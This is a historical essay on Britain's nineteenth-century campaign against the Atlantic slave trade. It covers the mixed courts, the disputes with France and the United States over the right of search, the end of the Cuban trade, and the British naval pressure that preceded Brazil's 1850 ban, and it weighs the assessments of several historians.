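Like Martinez's wartime figures, these shares are probably too high because they rely partly on court records. The database covers a little over 80 percent of the voyages historians think took place. If it contains every voyage that came to court but only 80 percent of the total, 18.8 percent of known voyages is 15 percent of all voyages, or about one in seven. The true correction is probably smaller because records for the later years are more complete.

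### Freetown, Havana and Rio

*Liberated Africans in the Atlantic World* (Nelson 2015) lists every ship that the Havana and Rio courts tried. The table shows its totals beside those for Freetown.

| | Freetown (to end of 1845) | Havana | Rio de Janeiro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships tried | 528 | 55 | 39 |
| Ships condemned | 501 (95%) | 48 (87%) | 25 (64%) |
| People freed | about 65,000 | about 10,000 | about 3,000 |
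| What freed people faced | Army service, a small plot of land, or an apprenticeship in the West Indies | Apprenticeship of at least 5 to 7 years | Apprenticeship of at least 14 years |

Freetown had the busiest courts because the navy patrolled mainly off West Africa and the local colonial government supported the courts. The judges in Havana and Rio worked in cities that depended on slavery.

Havana's court condemned its first ship, the Relampago, in 1824. The city council asked the captain general, who governed Cuba for Spain, to suspend the sentence. He refused, but said he might have been inclined to agree if the case had involved only Spanish law. In 1829 William Macleay, a British commissioner at Havana, thought this arrangement suited the Spanish authorities well, because they could carry out the court's decisions and let Britain take the blame while leaving their own law against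 the trade unenforced. Several of the Spanish judges were rich planters, and some of the British commissioners owned slaves.

The obstruction at Rio was more open. Between late 1833 and early 1838, captives waited an average of 135 days from the start of a case to be freed. They normally had to wait on the slave ship, because kidnappers might seize them on land. In 1838, 47 people died in five weeks on one ship, the Flor de Luanda. The navy eventually stationed old warships in the harbours to house captives during trials, the Romney at Havana from 1837 and the Crescent at Rio by 1840.

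In April 1839, after the navy had brought in several slavers in quick succession, a crowd in Rio helped the captain of the slave ship Ganges escape and threw stones at the boat pursuing him. Two days later, several hundred people surrounded the courthouse. The court suspended its work and then questioned witnesses at the naval arsenal, which they could reach by sea. Slave traders encouraged the unrest, but people also had a real grievance, because a British guard on the Ganges had shot dead a Brazilian passenger on a passing steamer.

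Martinez thinks such threats slowed the courts without seriously hampering them. The condemnation rates partly support her, since even the Rio court condemned nearly two-thirds of the ships it tried. But a court that took more than four months to free people from a slave ship was failing many of them, regardless of its verdict.

### What freedom meant

Under the Portuguese treaty, a court handed the people it freed to the government of the place where it sat, which was to employ them "as servants or free labourers". Their fate therefore depended heavily on where the navy took their ship.

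At Freetown most of the freed captives became ordinary labourers, and Martinez judges that they lived no worse than the colony's other free Africans. Haslam is less positive, noting that critics compared their position to slavery and that a certificate of freedom did not always protect its holder from kidnappers. Until 1853 it was unclear whether they were British subjects.

In Cuba and Brazil, freed people became apprentices. The government kept some for public works and hired out others, often to influential people. They built roads and worked in factories and mines, and many were still apprentices long after their terms should have ended. Nelson found that some were falsely reported dead so that they could be enslaved again. Palmerston called the apprentices "virtually slaves", yet George Jackson, a British commissioner at Rio, hired some.

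In 1841 a woman was working on a sugar plantation, although the Havana court had freed her years earlier. The family in charge of her apprenticeship had sent her there as a slave. When she learned that her daughter might be sold, she hid the girl with friends, who took her to the British consulate. The authorities jailed the mother and the friends. The consul eventually secured certificates of freedom for both mother and daughter, but few apprentices had such help. Britain also moved some freed people from Havana to its own colonies, and critics accused it of taking them for their labour. Cuba's last apprentices gained a legal guarantee of full freedom only in 1870.

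### Were these human rights courts?

Martinez calls the mixed courts the first international human rights courts. They were permanent, had judges from different countries, applied international law and served a humanitarian purpose. She also argues that no other international human rights court has directly affected as many people. For comparison, the International Court of Justice heard 136 cases in roughly its first sixty years.

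Bethell is more modest in his assessment, writing that the navy's West African squadron never caught more than a small proportion of the slavers bound for Cuba and Brazil, although he thinks it did remarkably well with a few poor ships and restrictive treaties. From 1839, and especially after 1845, captors took more of their prizes to British vice admiralty courts, and Britain let the mixed courts run down. The British judge's post at Freetown was vacant from 1848 to 1859. The Anglo-American courts created in 1862 never heard a case. Haslam cites a supporting count by the historian David Eltis, in which the mixed courts handled only 572 of the 1,635 slave ships that courts condemned or treated as condemned between 1808 and 1867.

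Bethell wrote decades before Martinez's database existed, and "small proportion" looks too low for the 1830s. But Eltis's count shows that the mixed courts were not the largest part of the campaign. Nelson also doubts that the courts at Havana and Rio did much to reduce the trade. She thinks they mattered because of the people they freed, whose presence reminded slaveholders that anyone imported illegally might have a claim to freedom.

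Haslam objects to the words "human rights". She examines four Freetown cases, those of the Sinceridade, the Activo, the Perpetuo Defensor and the Maria da Gloria. In each, the ship had been trading illegally, but the court ordered its return because the navy had seized it in the wrong place. The captives had no right to freedom that the judges could enforce, and the court would free them only if a British officer had followed the rules. In the first three cases, they avoided being returned because the parties made a deal, or because the captives resisted and a sympathetic official let them stay ashore.

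Haslam is right about the law, because the courts took much of their procedure from prize courts, which decide who owns a captured ship, and counted the people aboard as part of the owner's loss. Martinez's case is stronger on results, because most seizures were lawful and the courts freed nearly everyone who survived them. Whether they were human rights courts depends on whether such a court must recognise a right or need only protect people.

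At least one official saw the problem at the time. In 1828 the King's Advocate, a senior legal adviser to the British government, wrote that the judges should have asked whether a slave trader who broke the treaty could claim anything back at all, rather than whether he could claim the value of his captives. The government did not settle the point, and in 1834 the judges in the Maria da Gloria case treated it as settled that the owner could reclaim his captives but not money for them. By then 78 of them had died on the way to Freetown and five more after arriving. The ship left for Brazil with 240 people aboard, while 64 too ill to travel stayed behind.

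## France and the United States refuse British search

Portugal gave in after three years of seizures because it could not fight Britain, but France and the United States could. Both had banned the slave trade, and Martinez finds that by the 1830s their own authorities had largely stopped slave imports into the United States and the French Caribbean. But slavers supplying Cuba and Brazil could still sail under a French or American flag. After Le Louis, a British captain could search them in peacetime only with the flag state's consent, which Britain could not buy or force.

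### The French conventions of 1831 and 1833

Louis XVIII banned the French slave trade in 1818, but shipowners continued it, according to *Guizot and slavery* (Bergeret, 2020). In 1830 a revolution put Louis-Philippe on the throne, and the new government soon agreed to a mutual right of search.

France limited that right. The *Convention between His Majesty and the King of the French* of 30 November 1831 allowed searches off West Africa, from 15 degrees north to 10 degrees south, and within twenty leagues (about 110 kilometres) of Madagascar, Cuba, Puerto Rico and Brazil. Each cruiser needed a warrant from both governments. Neither country could have more than twice as many authorised cruisers as the other, which stopped the larger British navy from doing all the searching. France also refused to join a mixed court, so a British officer who seized a French slaver off West Africa had to hand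 it to the French authorities at Gorée.

A supplement of March 1833 added an equipment clause, two years before Spain accepted one. The clause listed nine signs of a slave ship, and an owner whose ship had any of them could not claim compensation, even if the court released the ship.

Few slavers used the French flag after 1831, by Martinez's count. France's own enforcement was probably part of the reason, but slavers now also risked capture by two navies instead of one.

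### The French Chamber turns against search

In December 1841 Britain, France, Austria, Prussia and Russia signed a treaty that would have extended the right of search. The treaty caused great anger in France, partly because Austria, Prussia and Russia were land powers with little at stake at sea, according to Allain (2006), *Fydor Martens and the Question of Slavery at the Brussels Conference*.

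The timing was also bad, because Britain had sided with the same three powers against France a year earlier in a crisis over Egyptian influence in Syria. Adolphe Thiers had lost office over his anti-British policy, and his successor and rival, François Guizot, now had to defend a treaty with Britain. According to Bergeret, Thiers organised months of opposition in parliament and the press. Critics could cite real incidents, such as Britain's 1839 seizure of the Senegambia, which was carrying hired workers to Cayenne. Some in France also believed that British officers used searches to gather commercial intelligence. One speaker in the House of Lords answered in 1844 that Britain submitted five times as many ships to search as France did, and that British consuls could learn far more about French commerce than British cruisers could (Hansard).

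The other four powers ratified the treaty, but France refused. The Chamber of Deputies voted unanimously against search in 1842, 1843 and 1844. Guizot at first would not ask Britain to give up the conventions of 1831 and 1833 as well, because he expected a humiliating refusal. He asked once the British government proved more flexible than he had feared.

Palmerston, by then in opposition, debated the causes of France's refusal with the prime minister, Sir Robert Peel, in July 1845. Hansard records that Palmerston blamed a conspiracy of slave traders, and said some of them were raising money in Cuba to have French newspapers attack England. Peel blamed the dispute over Syria. Peel's explanation is more convincing, since Palmerston agreed that the French slave trade was practically over. But French merchants did have some commercial interest in the slave trade. *French Policy towards Trading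 with African and Brazilian Slave Merchants, 1840–1853* (Jennings 2009) finds that French ships carried goods for the trade from 1840 and that French governments condoned it.

### Twenty-six ships each

Under a convention of 29 May 1845, Britain and France were each to keep 26 warships off West Africa. French cruisers would deal with French ships, while British cruisers would deal with British ships and those of Britain's treaty partners. The two governments suspended the old search conventions for ten years, after which the conventions would lapse unless both sides revived them.

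Palmerston thought Britain had surrendered a valuable right for nothing. He told the Commons that about 106 British and French ships had held search warrants at any one time since 1840, and that the new squadrons totalled half that number. The old conventions had also covered the coasts of Cuba and Brazil. He said a slaver could defeat the new system by carrying two captains and two sets of papers, one British and one French. It would show a French cruiser its British flag, captain and papers, and a British cruiser its French ones. British and French cruisers would have to hunt in pairs, "like the Siamese twins", to catch it.

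Peel replied that a right of search was only as useful as the French cooperation behind it. He also pointed out that the old zone had stopped at 10 degrees south, although many of the captives shipped to Brazil came from farther down the coast. The new zone extended to 16 degrees south.

Events mostly favoured Peel. Martinez finds that the French flag remained rare in the slave trade after 1845. Her data would miss some ships that carried several flags, so Palmerston's trick may sometimes have worked. But a slaver under French colours still faced 26 French warships. It mattered little to Britain's aims which country policed the French flag, as long as one did.

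### Did the quarrel damage Britain's alliances?

Kaufmann and Pape consider the dispute with France the worst damage the campaign did to British security. In their account, it helped prevent Britain and France from repairing the entente they had formed in 1830. Without France, Britain had to seek an alliance in 1845 with Russia, its most serious rival. That encouraged Tsar Nicholas I to press the Ottoman Empire harder than he would have if he had known Britain would oppose him, and so contributed to the Crimean War.

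Each step of this argument is possible, but the later steps are weaker. The entente was already in trouble over Syria, and if Peel was right, the anger about search was mostly a result of that crisis. The search dispute then prolonged the grievance for another four years, which did real but smaller harm. The convention of 1845 settled the dispute, and Britain and France fought Russia as allies in the Crimean War. The tsar may well have misjudged Britain, but a quarrel settled eight years before the war can explain only a little of that.

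Kielstra writes in *The Politics of Slave Trade Suppression in Britain and France, 1814-48* that the dispute over search almost led to war with France in 1845. But Peel and Palmerston agreed that year that France's refusal to ratify had not been a cause for war. Britain avoided a worse quarrel by giving up search, which it could do because France was willing to send its own ships.

### Impressment and the American refusal

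Americans particularly disliked British boarding parties because, during Britain's wars with France, Royal Navy captains who were short of men had taken sailors off American merchant ships and forced them into service. This practice, called impressment, took thousands of American citizens before the War of 1812, according to *The Trent Affair*. The peace treaty of 1814 committed both countries to use their best endeavours against the slave trade, but it contained no specific measures.

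American courts followed the same rule on search as Le Louis. In the Antelope case of 1825, which Allain quotes, Chief Justice John Marshall also held that the slave trade remained lawful for people whose governments had not forbidden it.

Britain and the United States came close to an agreement in 1824. Congress had made slave trading piracy, punishable by death, in 1820, and any navy may stop a suspected pirate. President James Monroe thought mixed courts incompatible with the US Constitution, but he accepted a treaty under which both countries would treat slavers as pirates, search each other's ships and send the accused home for trial. The Senate attached conditions that Britain rejected. Ten years later Britain and France invited the United States to join their own convention, but it declined even though they offered to drop searches off the American coast.

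### Checking a flag and searching a ship

A slaver of any nation could hoist the American flag, so British ministers claimed a narrower power than search, usually called the right of visit. An officer would board a suspicious ship only to read its papers. If the papers were valid, he would leave, even if there were captives in the hold. If they were false, the ship was not American and the United States had no reason to complain.

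As Wellington had warned in 1839, an officer could check whether a ship was entitled to its flag only by boarding it. If the ship turned out to be American, armed British sailors had stopped a foreign merchant ship in peacetime, and its crew probably saw little difference between a visit and a search. Under the Admiralty's orders of December 1841, officers were not "even to visit United States' vessels", with or without slaves aboard, but they were also not to let other nations' ships escape "by merely hoisting" an American flag. These instructions were hard to follow together.

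In March 1840, Commander William Tucker of the British warship Wolverene and Lieutenant John Paine of the American warship Grampus worked around this by agreeing to patrol the African coast together. Tucker would hand over any slaver that proved to be American, and Paine would hand over any that Britain's treaties covered. Tucker regretted that the American warships stayed so briefly, but he believed their presence had discouraged many slavers from using the American flag. The US government disavowed the agreement in 1841. Kaufmann and Pape describe a war scare that year over the boarding dispute.

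### The American flag at work

The case of the Clara shows how an American flag could delay a slaver's condemnation even when the flag was false. The British navy captured the ship under American colours in 1839 and took it to New York with another ship, the Eagle. The US Attorney General concluded that both ships were really Spanish, so the US government refused to deal with them. The navy then had to take the case to the mixed court at Freetown, in West Africa, which condemned the ships as Spanish.

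The Webster-Ashburton Treaty of August 1842 was meant to solve the problem by committing the United States to keep a squadron on the African coast that would work alongside the British one. It gave neither navy a right to search the other country's ships. Britain later made a similar arrangement with France, whose navy was much more active than the American one. The US Navy brought in 103 slave ships for trial between 1837 and 1862, about four a year, most of them after the treaty. The Freetown courts alone had tried about twenty a year up to 1845.

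Martinez calls the American effort "reasonably vigorous" at times, while Kaufmann and Pape think the United States did almost nothing to stop slave ships from using its flag before 1862. The number of captures supports a view between these two. The effort was less successful in court, where prosecutors charged more than 100 people, but juries and judges convicted relatively few and only one was executed, in 1862.

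The squadron was also less useful because, for many years, American law did not cover ships that were equipped for slaving but had not yet loaded captives. Slavers therefore sailed to Africa under the American flag, which kept the British away and gave the Americans no grounds to seize them. Because an American slaver caught with captives risked a piracy charge, they changed to another flag once the captives were aboard. Counts of slave ships by flag may therefore miss many of these voyages.

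American ports supplied slave traders with ships as well as flags. In 1855 the schooner Mary E. Smith, illegally fitted out in Boston, carried about 400 captives from Africa to Brazil. The patrols did not stop it, but Brazil had begun to enforce its own ban by then, and the crew could find nowhere to land. Food and water were running out when a Brazilian warship captured the schooner.

### Off Cuba in 1858

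Slaves could still be landed in Cuba. The trade had almost stopped by the end of the 1840s, and British officials at Havana reported in January 1847 that no slave ships were arriving or leaving. Imports were at a record low in 1851 but rose again from the mid-1850s, as higher sugar prices made planters willing to pay more for slaves and the Cuban authorities relaxed their enforcement. Ships flying the American flag or no flag dominated this last period.

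In the spring of 1858 British cruisers stopped American ships around Cuba and the Gulf of Mexico. The US Senate demanded information on 14 May, and President James Buchanan sent the official reports five days later. A New York newspaper counted 32 American ships that the British had improperly detained. The British government told the Commons in June that a few officers might have been overzealous, but that the stories were "most grossly exaggerated" (Hansard).

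Britain nevertheless gave way, in effect dropping its claim to stop American ships to check their flag. In July George Dallas, the American minister in London, told an Independence Day gathering that the question of visiting American ships in peacetime was finally settled, and Lord Lyndhurst asked the Foreign Secretary to explain the terms (Hansard).

In 1859, Britain and France agreed on instructions that left their officers little power over each other's ships. According to Allain, if a ship showed no flag, an officer could fire a blank and then a shot aimed to miss. If it showed a flag, he had to leave it alone unless he had serious grounds to doubt its nationality. Even then, he could only send someone aboard to look at the papers, and the instructions forbade any question about the cargo.

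Martinez writes that by 1860 Britain was doing very little against the Cuban slave trade. British merchants cared about free navigation too, and the government did not want to give the United States an excuse to annex Cuba.

### Why Washington accepted search in 1862

American policy was already shifting before the Civil War. In the spring of 1860 Buchanan sent warships to Cuba, where they reportedly searched suspected Spanish and French slavers without any treaty right to do so. He complained to Congress that Cuba and Puerto Rico were the only parts of the civilised world that still tolerated the slave trade. The Confederate constitution of March 1861 banned the trade, so even the slave states had formally rejected it. The remaining American objection was to British officers boarding American ships.

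The Civil War gave the United States reasons to drop its objection to British search. President Abraham Lincoln's government regarded the end of the slave trade as a moral cause, and it urgently wanted to keep Britain from intervening on the Confederate side. Relations were already tense because an American warship had taken two Confederate envoys off a British mail steamer, the Trent, in November 1861. When British diplomats proposed a search treaty, Secretary of State William Seward responded favourably in March 1862. He asked only that the draft appear to come from the United States, and the British faked a correspondence to make it look that way.

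The Senate unanimously approved the treaty on 25 April, giving both navies a right of search and setting up mixed courts at New York, Freetown and Cape Town. British governments had sought similar terms for nearly forty years, but the Americans agreed only when they had their own reasons to. Seward's fear of British intervention gave Britain some leverage, but Britain had not threatened to intervene over the slave trade.

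### The end of the Cuban trade

The Atlantic slave trade to Cuba shrank after 1862, and the last landing was probably in 1867 (Wills 2012, *The Royal Navy and the suppression of the Atlantic slave trade*). Martinez thinks the American treaty was the catalyst, because it removed the last flag that protected slave ships from British search and persuaded the Cuban authorities that the trade was finished. She goes further and argues that American participation was probably enough to end the trade.

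That is too strong. The American flag was open to slavers throughout the 1840s and 1850s, but the Cuban trade rose and fell several times in those years. The changes follow Spanish enforcement and the price of sugar more closely:

| | Cuban slave trade | Conditions in Cuba | American flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1840s | Fell sharply | Governor enforced the ban | Safe from British search |
| By the end of 1844 | Revived | New governor took a payment for each slave | Safe from British search |
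| 1846 to 1851 | Very low | Stricter Spanish law of 1845 | Safe from British search |
| Mid-1850s to 1861 | Grew again | Enforcement relaxed, sugar prices rose | Safe from British search |
| 1862 to 1867 | Declined and ended | Enforcement tightened, sugar prices fell | Open to search by treaty |

The first two rows are based on a British dispatch to Madrid that Peel read out in 1845, and on Palmerston's speech in the same debate. Both men had an interest in blaming Spanish officials, but they were political opponents and gave much the same account of the governors. Palmerston said a governor mattered so much because nobody can land several hundred people on a settled coast and sell them to estates if the government is determined to prevent it. Smugglers of brandy, he said, can sink the kegs offshore and collect them later.

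The treaty coincided with the final decline of the Cuban slave trade, and it probably made Cuban officials less willing to protect the trade. But the prices of slaves and sugar were also falling, opinion in Cuba was changing, and the American war had made slavery itself look doomed. Nobody can separate these causes cleanly because they all occurred within a few years.

Kaufmann and Pape attribute Cuba's eventual enforcement to British coercion. Their case is weak for the 1860s, when Britain had largely stopped applying force around the island, but better for earlier decades. British diplomats had demanded the penal law that Spain passed in 1845, and British patrols had helped make slaves expensive. Britain had also spent forty-five years using treaties to make other flags unsafe for slavers. Without those treaties, slavers who lost the American flag in 1862 could have bought the use of another.

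## Brazil, 1826 to 1852: treaty, naval force and a domestic ban

The Brazilian slave trade was larger than the Cuban one and ended much more suddenly. About 60,000 captives landed in Brazil in 1848, but fewer than 1,000 did in 1852. Between those years British warships entered Brazilian ports and seized slave ships there, so Brazil is the clearest case of coercion in the campaign.

### The price of recognition

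Brazil declared independence from Portugal in September 1822 and badly wanted recognition from other states. Recognition would help it borrow abroad, discourage Portugal from trying to recover it, and strengthen the new emperor, Pedro I, against breakaway provinces (Bethell 2018, *Britain and Brazil (1808–1914)*). The British foreign secretary, George Canning, saw that this put Brazil "at our mercy" over the slave trade. He had his own reasons to recognise Brazil, including a commercial treaty that was about to expire, but he made abolition of the trade a condition.

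Canning's envoy, Sir Charles Stuart, persuaded Portugal to accept Brazilian independence in August 1825, in return for £2 million from Brazil. Stuart then signed two treaties with Brazil, but Canning rejected them because he thought Stuart had conceded too much. A second envoy, Robert Gordon, obtained the final slave trade treaty on 23 November 1826. Gordon admitted that Brazil had agreed to Britain's terms "in opposition to the views and wishes of the whole Empire".

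According to *Seeking Capture, Resisting Seizure* (Brito, 2023), Article I of the treaty banned Brazilians from taking part in the slave trade from 13 March 1830, three years after ratification. Participation after that date would be "deemed and treated as Piracy". The other articles copied Britain's 1817 agreement with Portugal, including the right of search, the mixed courts and a clause that ended those powers fifteen years after the total ban began, but Article I had no expiry date.

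### The law of 1831

Brazil passed its own ban on 7 November 1831. The law freed every slave who entered the country from then on. Importers faced three to nine years in prison, a fine and the cost of sending the captives back to Africa. Brazilians came to describe it as *para inglês ver*, "for the English to see".

Bethell thinks nobody meant to enforce Brazil's 1831 ban on slave imports. Brito is less dismissive of the ban, because imports fell considerably in its first three years. Some officials did try to enforce it, but traders had also rushed captives in before the ban, so planters probably needed fewer for a while. Then demand for coffee grew and the slave trade recovered.

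The government could not stop the slave trade. Between 1832 and 1838 Brazil had five major provincial revolts, and local landowners came to control much of the militia. Some naval officers refused to command ships sent to catch slavers. In 1836 the president of Bahia, a large slaveholding province, complained that importers were rarely prosecuted and that juries acquitted those who were. The next year the Marquis of Barbacena proposed to pursue slave ships harder while making it legal to buy captives once ashore. The proposal satisfied neither the planters' allies nor the few abolitionists in parliament.

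The ban even brought in new traders. According to the Slave Wrecks Project's *The Camargo*, the planter Joaquim Souza Breves entered the business only after it became illegal. The project links him to at least eleven landings that brought 4,388 captives to his properties between 1837 and 1852.

Bethell estimates illegal imports between 1831 and 1850 at more than 750,000 people, or roughly 38,000 a year. SlaveVoyages, a public database of slaving voyages, estimates that ships under the Portuguese and Brazilian flags took 1.3 million people from Africa between 1826 and 1850. That figure is higher partly because it covers more years, includes people who died at sea and counts voyages by flag, whatever their destination. The database's total for all flags averages about 71,000 people a year, well above Kaufmann and Pape's average, so the trade was probably larger than their account suggests.

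### The Aberdeen Act of 1845

The search powers were due to end on 13 March 1845, a date Palmerston had given Brazil. In 1831 a Brazilian diplomat had argued that the mixed courts no longer had a purpose because the whole trade was now illegal. Palmerston replied that they had fifteen years to run from March 1830. Brazil's Council of State, which advised the emperor, went back to this reply in 1845. On 12 March the Brazilian government gave notice that the search powers would lapse the next day, but it allowed the courts six more months to finish pending cases.

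According to *The aftermath of the Aberdeen Act*, a chapter of Bethell's 1970 history of the subject, Brazilian ministers reasoned that once the old treaty lapsed, Britain would have to accept a new one on Brazilian terms or give up. One councillor, Lopes Gama, wanted to agree a new treaty before the old one lapsed, warning that the piracy article would survive and that no other rules would then restrain Britain.

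Gama was right. Aberdeen, the foreign secretary, asked the government's lawyers what rights Britain still had. They conceded that the search powers had ended, but held that Article I still allowed Britain to seize Brazilian slavers on the high seas and punish them as pirates. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (MacMillan, 2012) notes that Aberdeen had been confident of getting "such an opinion as we desire". The lawyers later showed less confidence in their opinion.

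Parliament passed the Aberdeen Act on 8 August 1845. According to the text on pdavis.nl, the Act differed from the treaty system in three important ways. British admiralty courts, with no Brazilian judge, would decide whether a seizure was lawful. Nobody could sue the officers who made it. The authorities had to break up a condemned ship unless the navy bought it, so slavers could no longer buy their ships back at auction. The Act did not let British courts punish the crews, which is why Peel called it the "mildest measure" available.

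Brazil's main objection was that "piracy" in Article I was a promise about Brazilian law. Brazil had agreed to treat its own slave traders as pirates, and if it failed to do so, Britain could complain but could not treat them as pirates itself. In several later treaties with other American states, Britain had specified that each country would pass its own piracy law. Brazil also asked why the treaty included articles on search and mixed courts if Article I already gave Britain the power to seize and try Brazilian ships.

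Aberdeen answered that piracy was by definition a crime that every nation could punish, and that Brazil should have insisted on different wording if it meant something else. The reply was weak because Scott had ruled in Le Louis that slave trading was not piracy of that kind. Britain's own lawyers had also advised in 1835 that the courts in Rio should try Brazilian offenders under Brazilian law.

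In 1845 an English court sentenced to death the men who had killed the British prize crew on the Felicidade, a captured schooner. The appeal court overturned the convictions because the navy had seized the schooner unlawfully. The schooner was equipped for slaving but had no captives aboard, and the judges did not accept that slave trading was piracy under the law of nations.

Brazil had the stronger legal argument but no court in which to make it. This hardly mattered for the next few years, because the Act failed to reduce the trade. In 1846 Britain cut its duties on foreign sugar, which raised demand for slave-grown crops while the navy was trying to cut off the supply of slaves. Traders formed an association to share their losses, insured ships against capture and used slow old vessels as decoys. They landed 60,000 people in 1848, more than in any other year. Lord Howden, the British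 minister in Rio, told Palmerston that Brazil's parties were "alike in their hatred of us".

### British warships in Brazilian ports

Palmerston had returned to the Foreign Office in 1846, but he had little time to act because Parliament might end the naval patrols. In 1848 a Commons committee recommended withdrawing the West African squadron. In 1850 a motion to abandon the treaties and patrols lost by 232 votes to 154, after Palmerston and the prime minister, Lord John Russell, threatened to resign.

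Britain had already begun to move the campaign towards the Brazilian coast. In 1849 ships became available from a blockade of Buenos Aires, and a well-placed informant in Brazil gave the navy reliable intelligence. By June 1850 British warships were regularly entering Brazilian ports and seizing suspected slavers, and some crews went ashore. These seizures went beyond even the old search treaty, which had forbidden the navy to stop ships within range of shore batteries. In September Palmerston wrote that "half-civilized governments" must "not only see the stick but actually feel it".

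The worst clash came at Paranaguá, a port in southern Brazil, where a coastal fort and the British warship Cormorant exchanged fire. Rumours spread that Palmerston would blockade the whole country or declare war. Kaufmann and Pape even call the events of 1850 a short war, though Britain never declared one.

On 8 July most of the Chamber of Deputies favoured strong resistance. Three days later the emperor, Pedro II, chaired a full meeting of the Council of State, which concluded that Brazil could not sustain the conflict. A blockade would paralyse trade and cut off customs duties, which made up about half of the government's revenue. The slaves might revolt. Brazil was also preparing for war with Argentina and could not fight Britain at the same time. No other country had offered to help.

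The foreign minister, Paulino Soares de Sousa, presented these arguments to the deputies. He told them that the slave traders made most of the profit and that the planters would have to adapt. He said the rest of the civilised world opposed the trade and asked, "can we resist the torrent?"

The new law followed on 4 September 1850. It declared importing slaves to be piracy and left the punishment to Brazilian courts, which was how Brazil had always read the 1826 treaty. It also sent importers before naval judges, so they could no longer count on a friendly jury. Provincial presidents, police chiefs and magistrates enforced it. Imports fell to 3,278 people in 1851 and below 1,000 in 1852. The last known attempt at a landing was in 1855.

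The trade did not simply move elsewhere. By SlaveVoyages' estimates, ships under the Portuguese and Brazilian flags took only 9,309 people from Africa between 1851 and 1875. The number carried under the Spanish flag, mostly to Cuba, also fell by nearly half from the previous twenty-five years.

### Why Brazil stopped

MacMillan argues that Brazil's second law against the slave trade worked because the government by 1850 was strong enough to enforce a ban and could see that doing so was in its interests. He disputes the simpler explanation that British guns forced Brazil to stop, quoting the historian Niall Ferguson, who wrote that the British "simply sent a gunboat". MacMillan objects that this doesn't explain why the second law succeeded when a ban in 1831 had failed.

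*Slave resistance and the abolition of the trans-Atlantic slave trade to Brazil* (Graden, 2010) gives more weight to the slaves themselves. In the Malê revolt of January 1835, about 600 African slaves and freedmen, many of them Muslims, fought soldiers and police in the streets of Salvador, the capital of Bahia. In 1848 the authorities uncovered one plot in the far south and another in the coffee country around Rio and São Paulo. In March 1849 around 300 slaves rose at Queimado, in the province of Espírito Santo. Graden argues that such events convinced ministers that importing more slaves was dangerous.

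The dates allow a rough test of these explanations:

| | British pressure | Brazilian government | Revolts and plots | Imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1831 to 1834 | Search under the treaty | Made some effort to enforce the new law | None comparable to 1835 | Low |
| 1835 to 1838 | Search under the treaty | Very weak | Malê revolt | Rose |
| 1839 to 1842 | Many more seizures, under the 1839 Act against Portugal | Regaining control of the provinces | None comparable to 1835 | Fell |
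| 1843 to 1848 | Navy kept out of Brazilian waters from 1844, Aberdeen Act at sea from 1845 | Stronger, but ineffective against the trade | Plots of 1848 | Rose to a peak |
| 1849 | More cruisers off the coast | Strong | Queimado rising | Near the peak |
| 1850 to 1852 | Seizures in ports | Strong, with a new law | Continued fear of revolt | Collapsed |

Fear of revolt alone does not explain the end of the trade well. Imports rose after 1835 and remained near their peak in 1849. Needell questions this explanation in *The Abolition of the Brazilian Slave Trade in 1850* (2001), and in a later book he asks how frightened the slaveholders could have been if they kept buying so eagerly. Graden answers that planters needed workers and put profit first, and that traders hurried to land captives before Britain could stop them. His answer is plausible for individual buyers, who each gained a worker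 while everyone shared the risk. But it also means fear alone would not have closed the trade.

Graden's best evidence is an 1852 statement by Eusébio de Queirós, the justice minister behind the 1850 law. Queirós said that signs of unrest in several districts had produced "a terror that I shall call salutary" and had turned planters against further imports. However, he was defending the law after the event, and it was less humiliating to cite Brazil's own safety than British warships. Ministers also apparently did not mention this fear when the Council of State discussed the trade in January 1850. To explain this, Graden suggests that they despised Africans too much to credit them with such power and did not want to look weak. This may be true, but it is difficult to test.

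Fear of revolt probably mattered more in combination with the navy. The council worried in July that a conflict with Britain would encourage a revolt. Graden also finds that the plotters in the coffee country knew about the British patrols. Slaves who heard that a foreign navy was attacking the trade had some reason to hope it would go further.

Other historians point to yellow fever, which reached Rio around the beginning of 1850 and which some Brazilians blamed on slave ships. The date fits well, but Needell doubts this explanation too, and MacMillan's account of the council's reasons does not mention disease.

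The growing power of the central government explains more. From 1837 Conservative governments brought local judges and police back under central control. The Conservatives who took office in 1848 put down the last big provincial revolt the following year. By late 1849 they could probably have enforced a ban, which no earlier government could have done. But they had close ties to planters and merchants and had publicly defended slavery, so their ability to enforce a ban does not explain why they wanted one.

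MacMillan points to an internal memorandum, cited by both Bethell and Needell, as a sign that the Brazilian government was already acting against the trade. In it, Eusébio authorised police action against slave traders before British pressure intensified in January 1850. But the British buildup off the coast had begun in 1849, so the memorandum does not show what Brazil would have done without British pressure.

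The events of July are hard to explain without the British navy. The government gave way within weeks of the seizures in its ports, and the strength of the Brazilian state cannot have changed much between 8 and 11 July. The deputies and the council were different bodies, so the three days do not show a single change of mind, but the council was responding to a naval crisis. Needell, who knows the Brazilian politics of the period well, also supports Bethell's view that British pressure was central.

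British force best explains why the trade ended in 1850, while the main reason it did not return was that the Brazilian state had grown stronger. The fall in imports between 1839 and 1842 supports this explanation. Heavy seizures reduced the trade in those years, but it recovered when Britain eased enforcement because nobody in Brazil was suppressing it.

### MacMillan's case against the model

MacMillan wrote his article because supporters of military intervention had begun to cite the campaign as an example to follow. He argues that they rely on two and a half myths: that the campaign is a model for the present, that Britain alone deserves credit for its success, and that naval force achieved the result. The third is the half-myth because he partly accepts it. He describes 1850 as "coerced synchronisation", meaning that force pushed the Brazilian elite further in a direction it was already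 taking.

MacMillan also stresses that the British effort was fragile. It depended heavily on Palmerston, its legal basis was doubtful and support in Parliament was shrinking, so Britain might have given up if Brazil had held out longer. He also repeats Needell's view that a Liberal government in Rio would have answered the same pressure with protest, resistance and finally chaos.

He concludes that states should use force "sparingly, if at all". The evidence supports using it sparingly better than it supports not using it at all. By his own account, naval force broke a deadlock that nearly twenty-five years of treaties and protests had failed to break, and he does not show that Brazil would have acted soon without it. But he is right that the same gunboats would probably have achieved much less in 1835. Britain was lucky in its timing, since it sent the gunboats out of frustration, not because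 it had judged that Brazil was ready.

### Leaving the policing to Brazil

Britain could blockade Rio but not police thousands of kilometres of coast or inspect plantations inland. So it needed the Brazilian government to survive the crisis and then act against some of its own supporters. A harsher attack might have destroyed the government's authority, which the ban depended on.

Several things made the demand easier to accept. Many of the leading slave traders were Portuguese, and planters owed them large debts, so the government could act against the traders without losing the support of all the planters. The heavy imports of the late 1840s had left a temporary surplus of slaves, and planters could still buy from other parts of Brazil. Palmerston had expected naval pressure to counter the traders' influence over Brazilian politics and give their opponents room to act.

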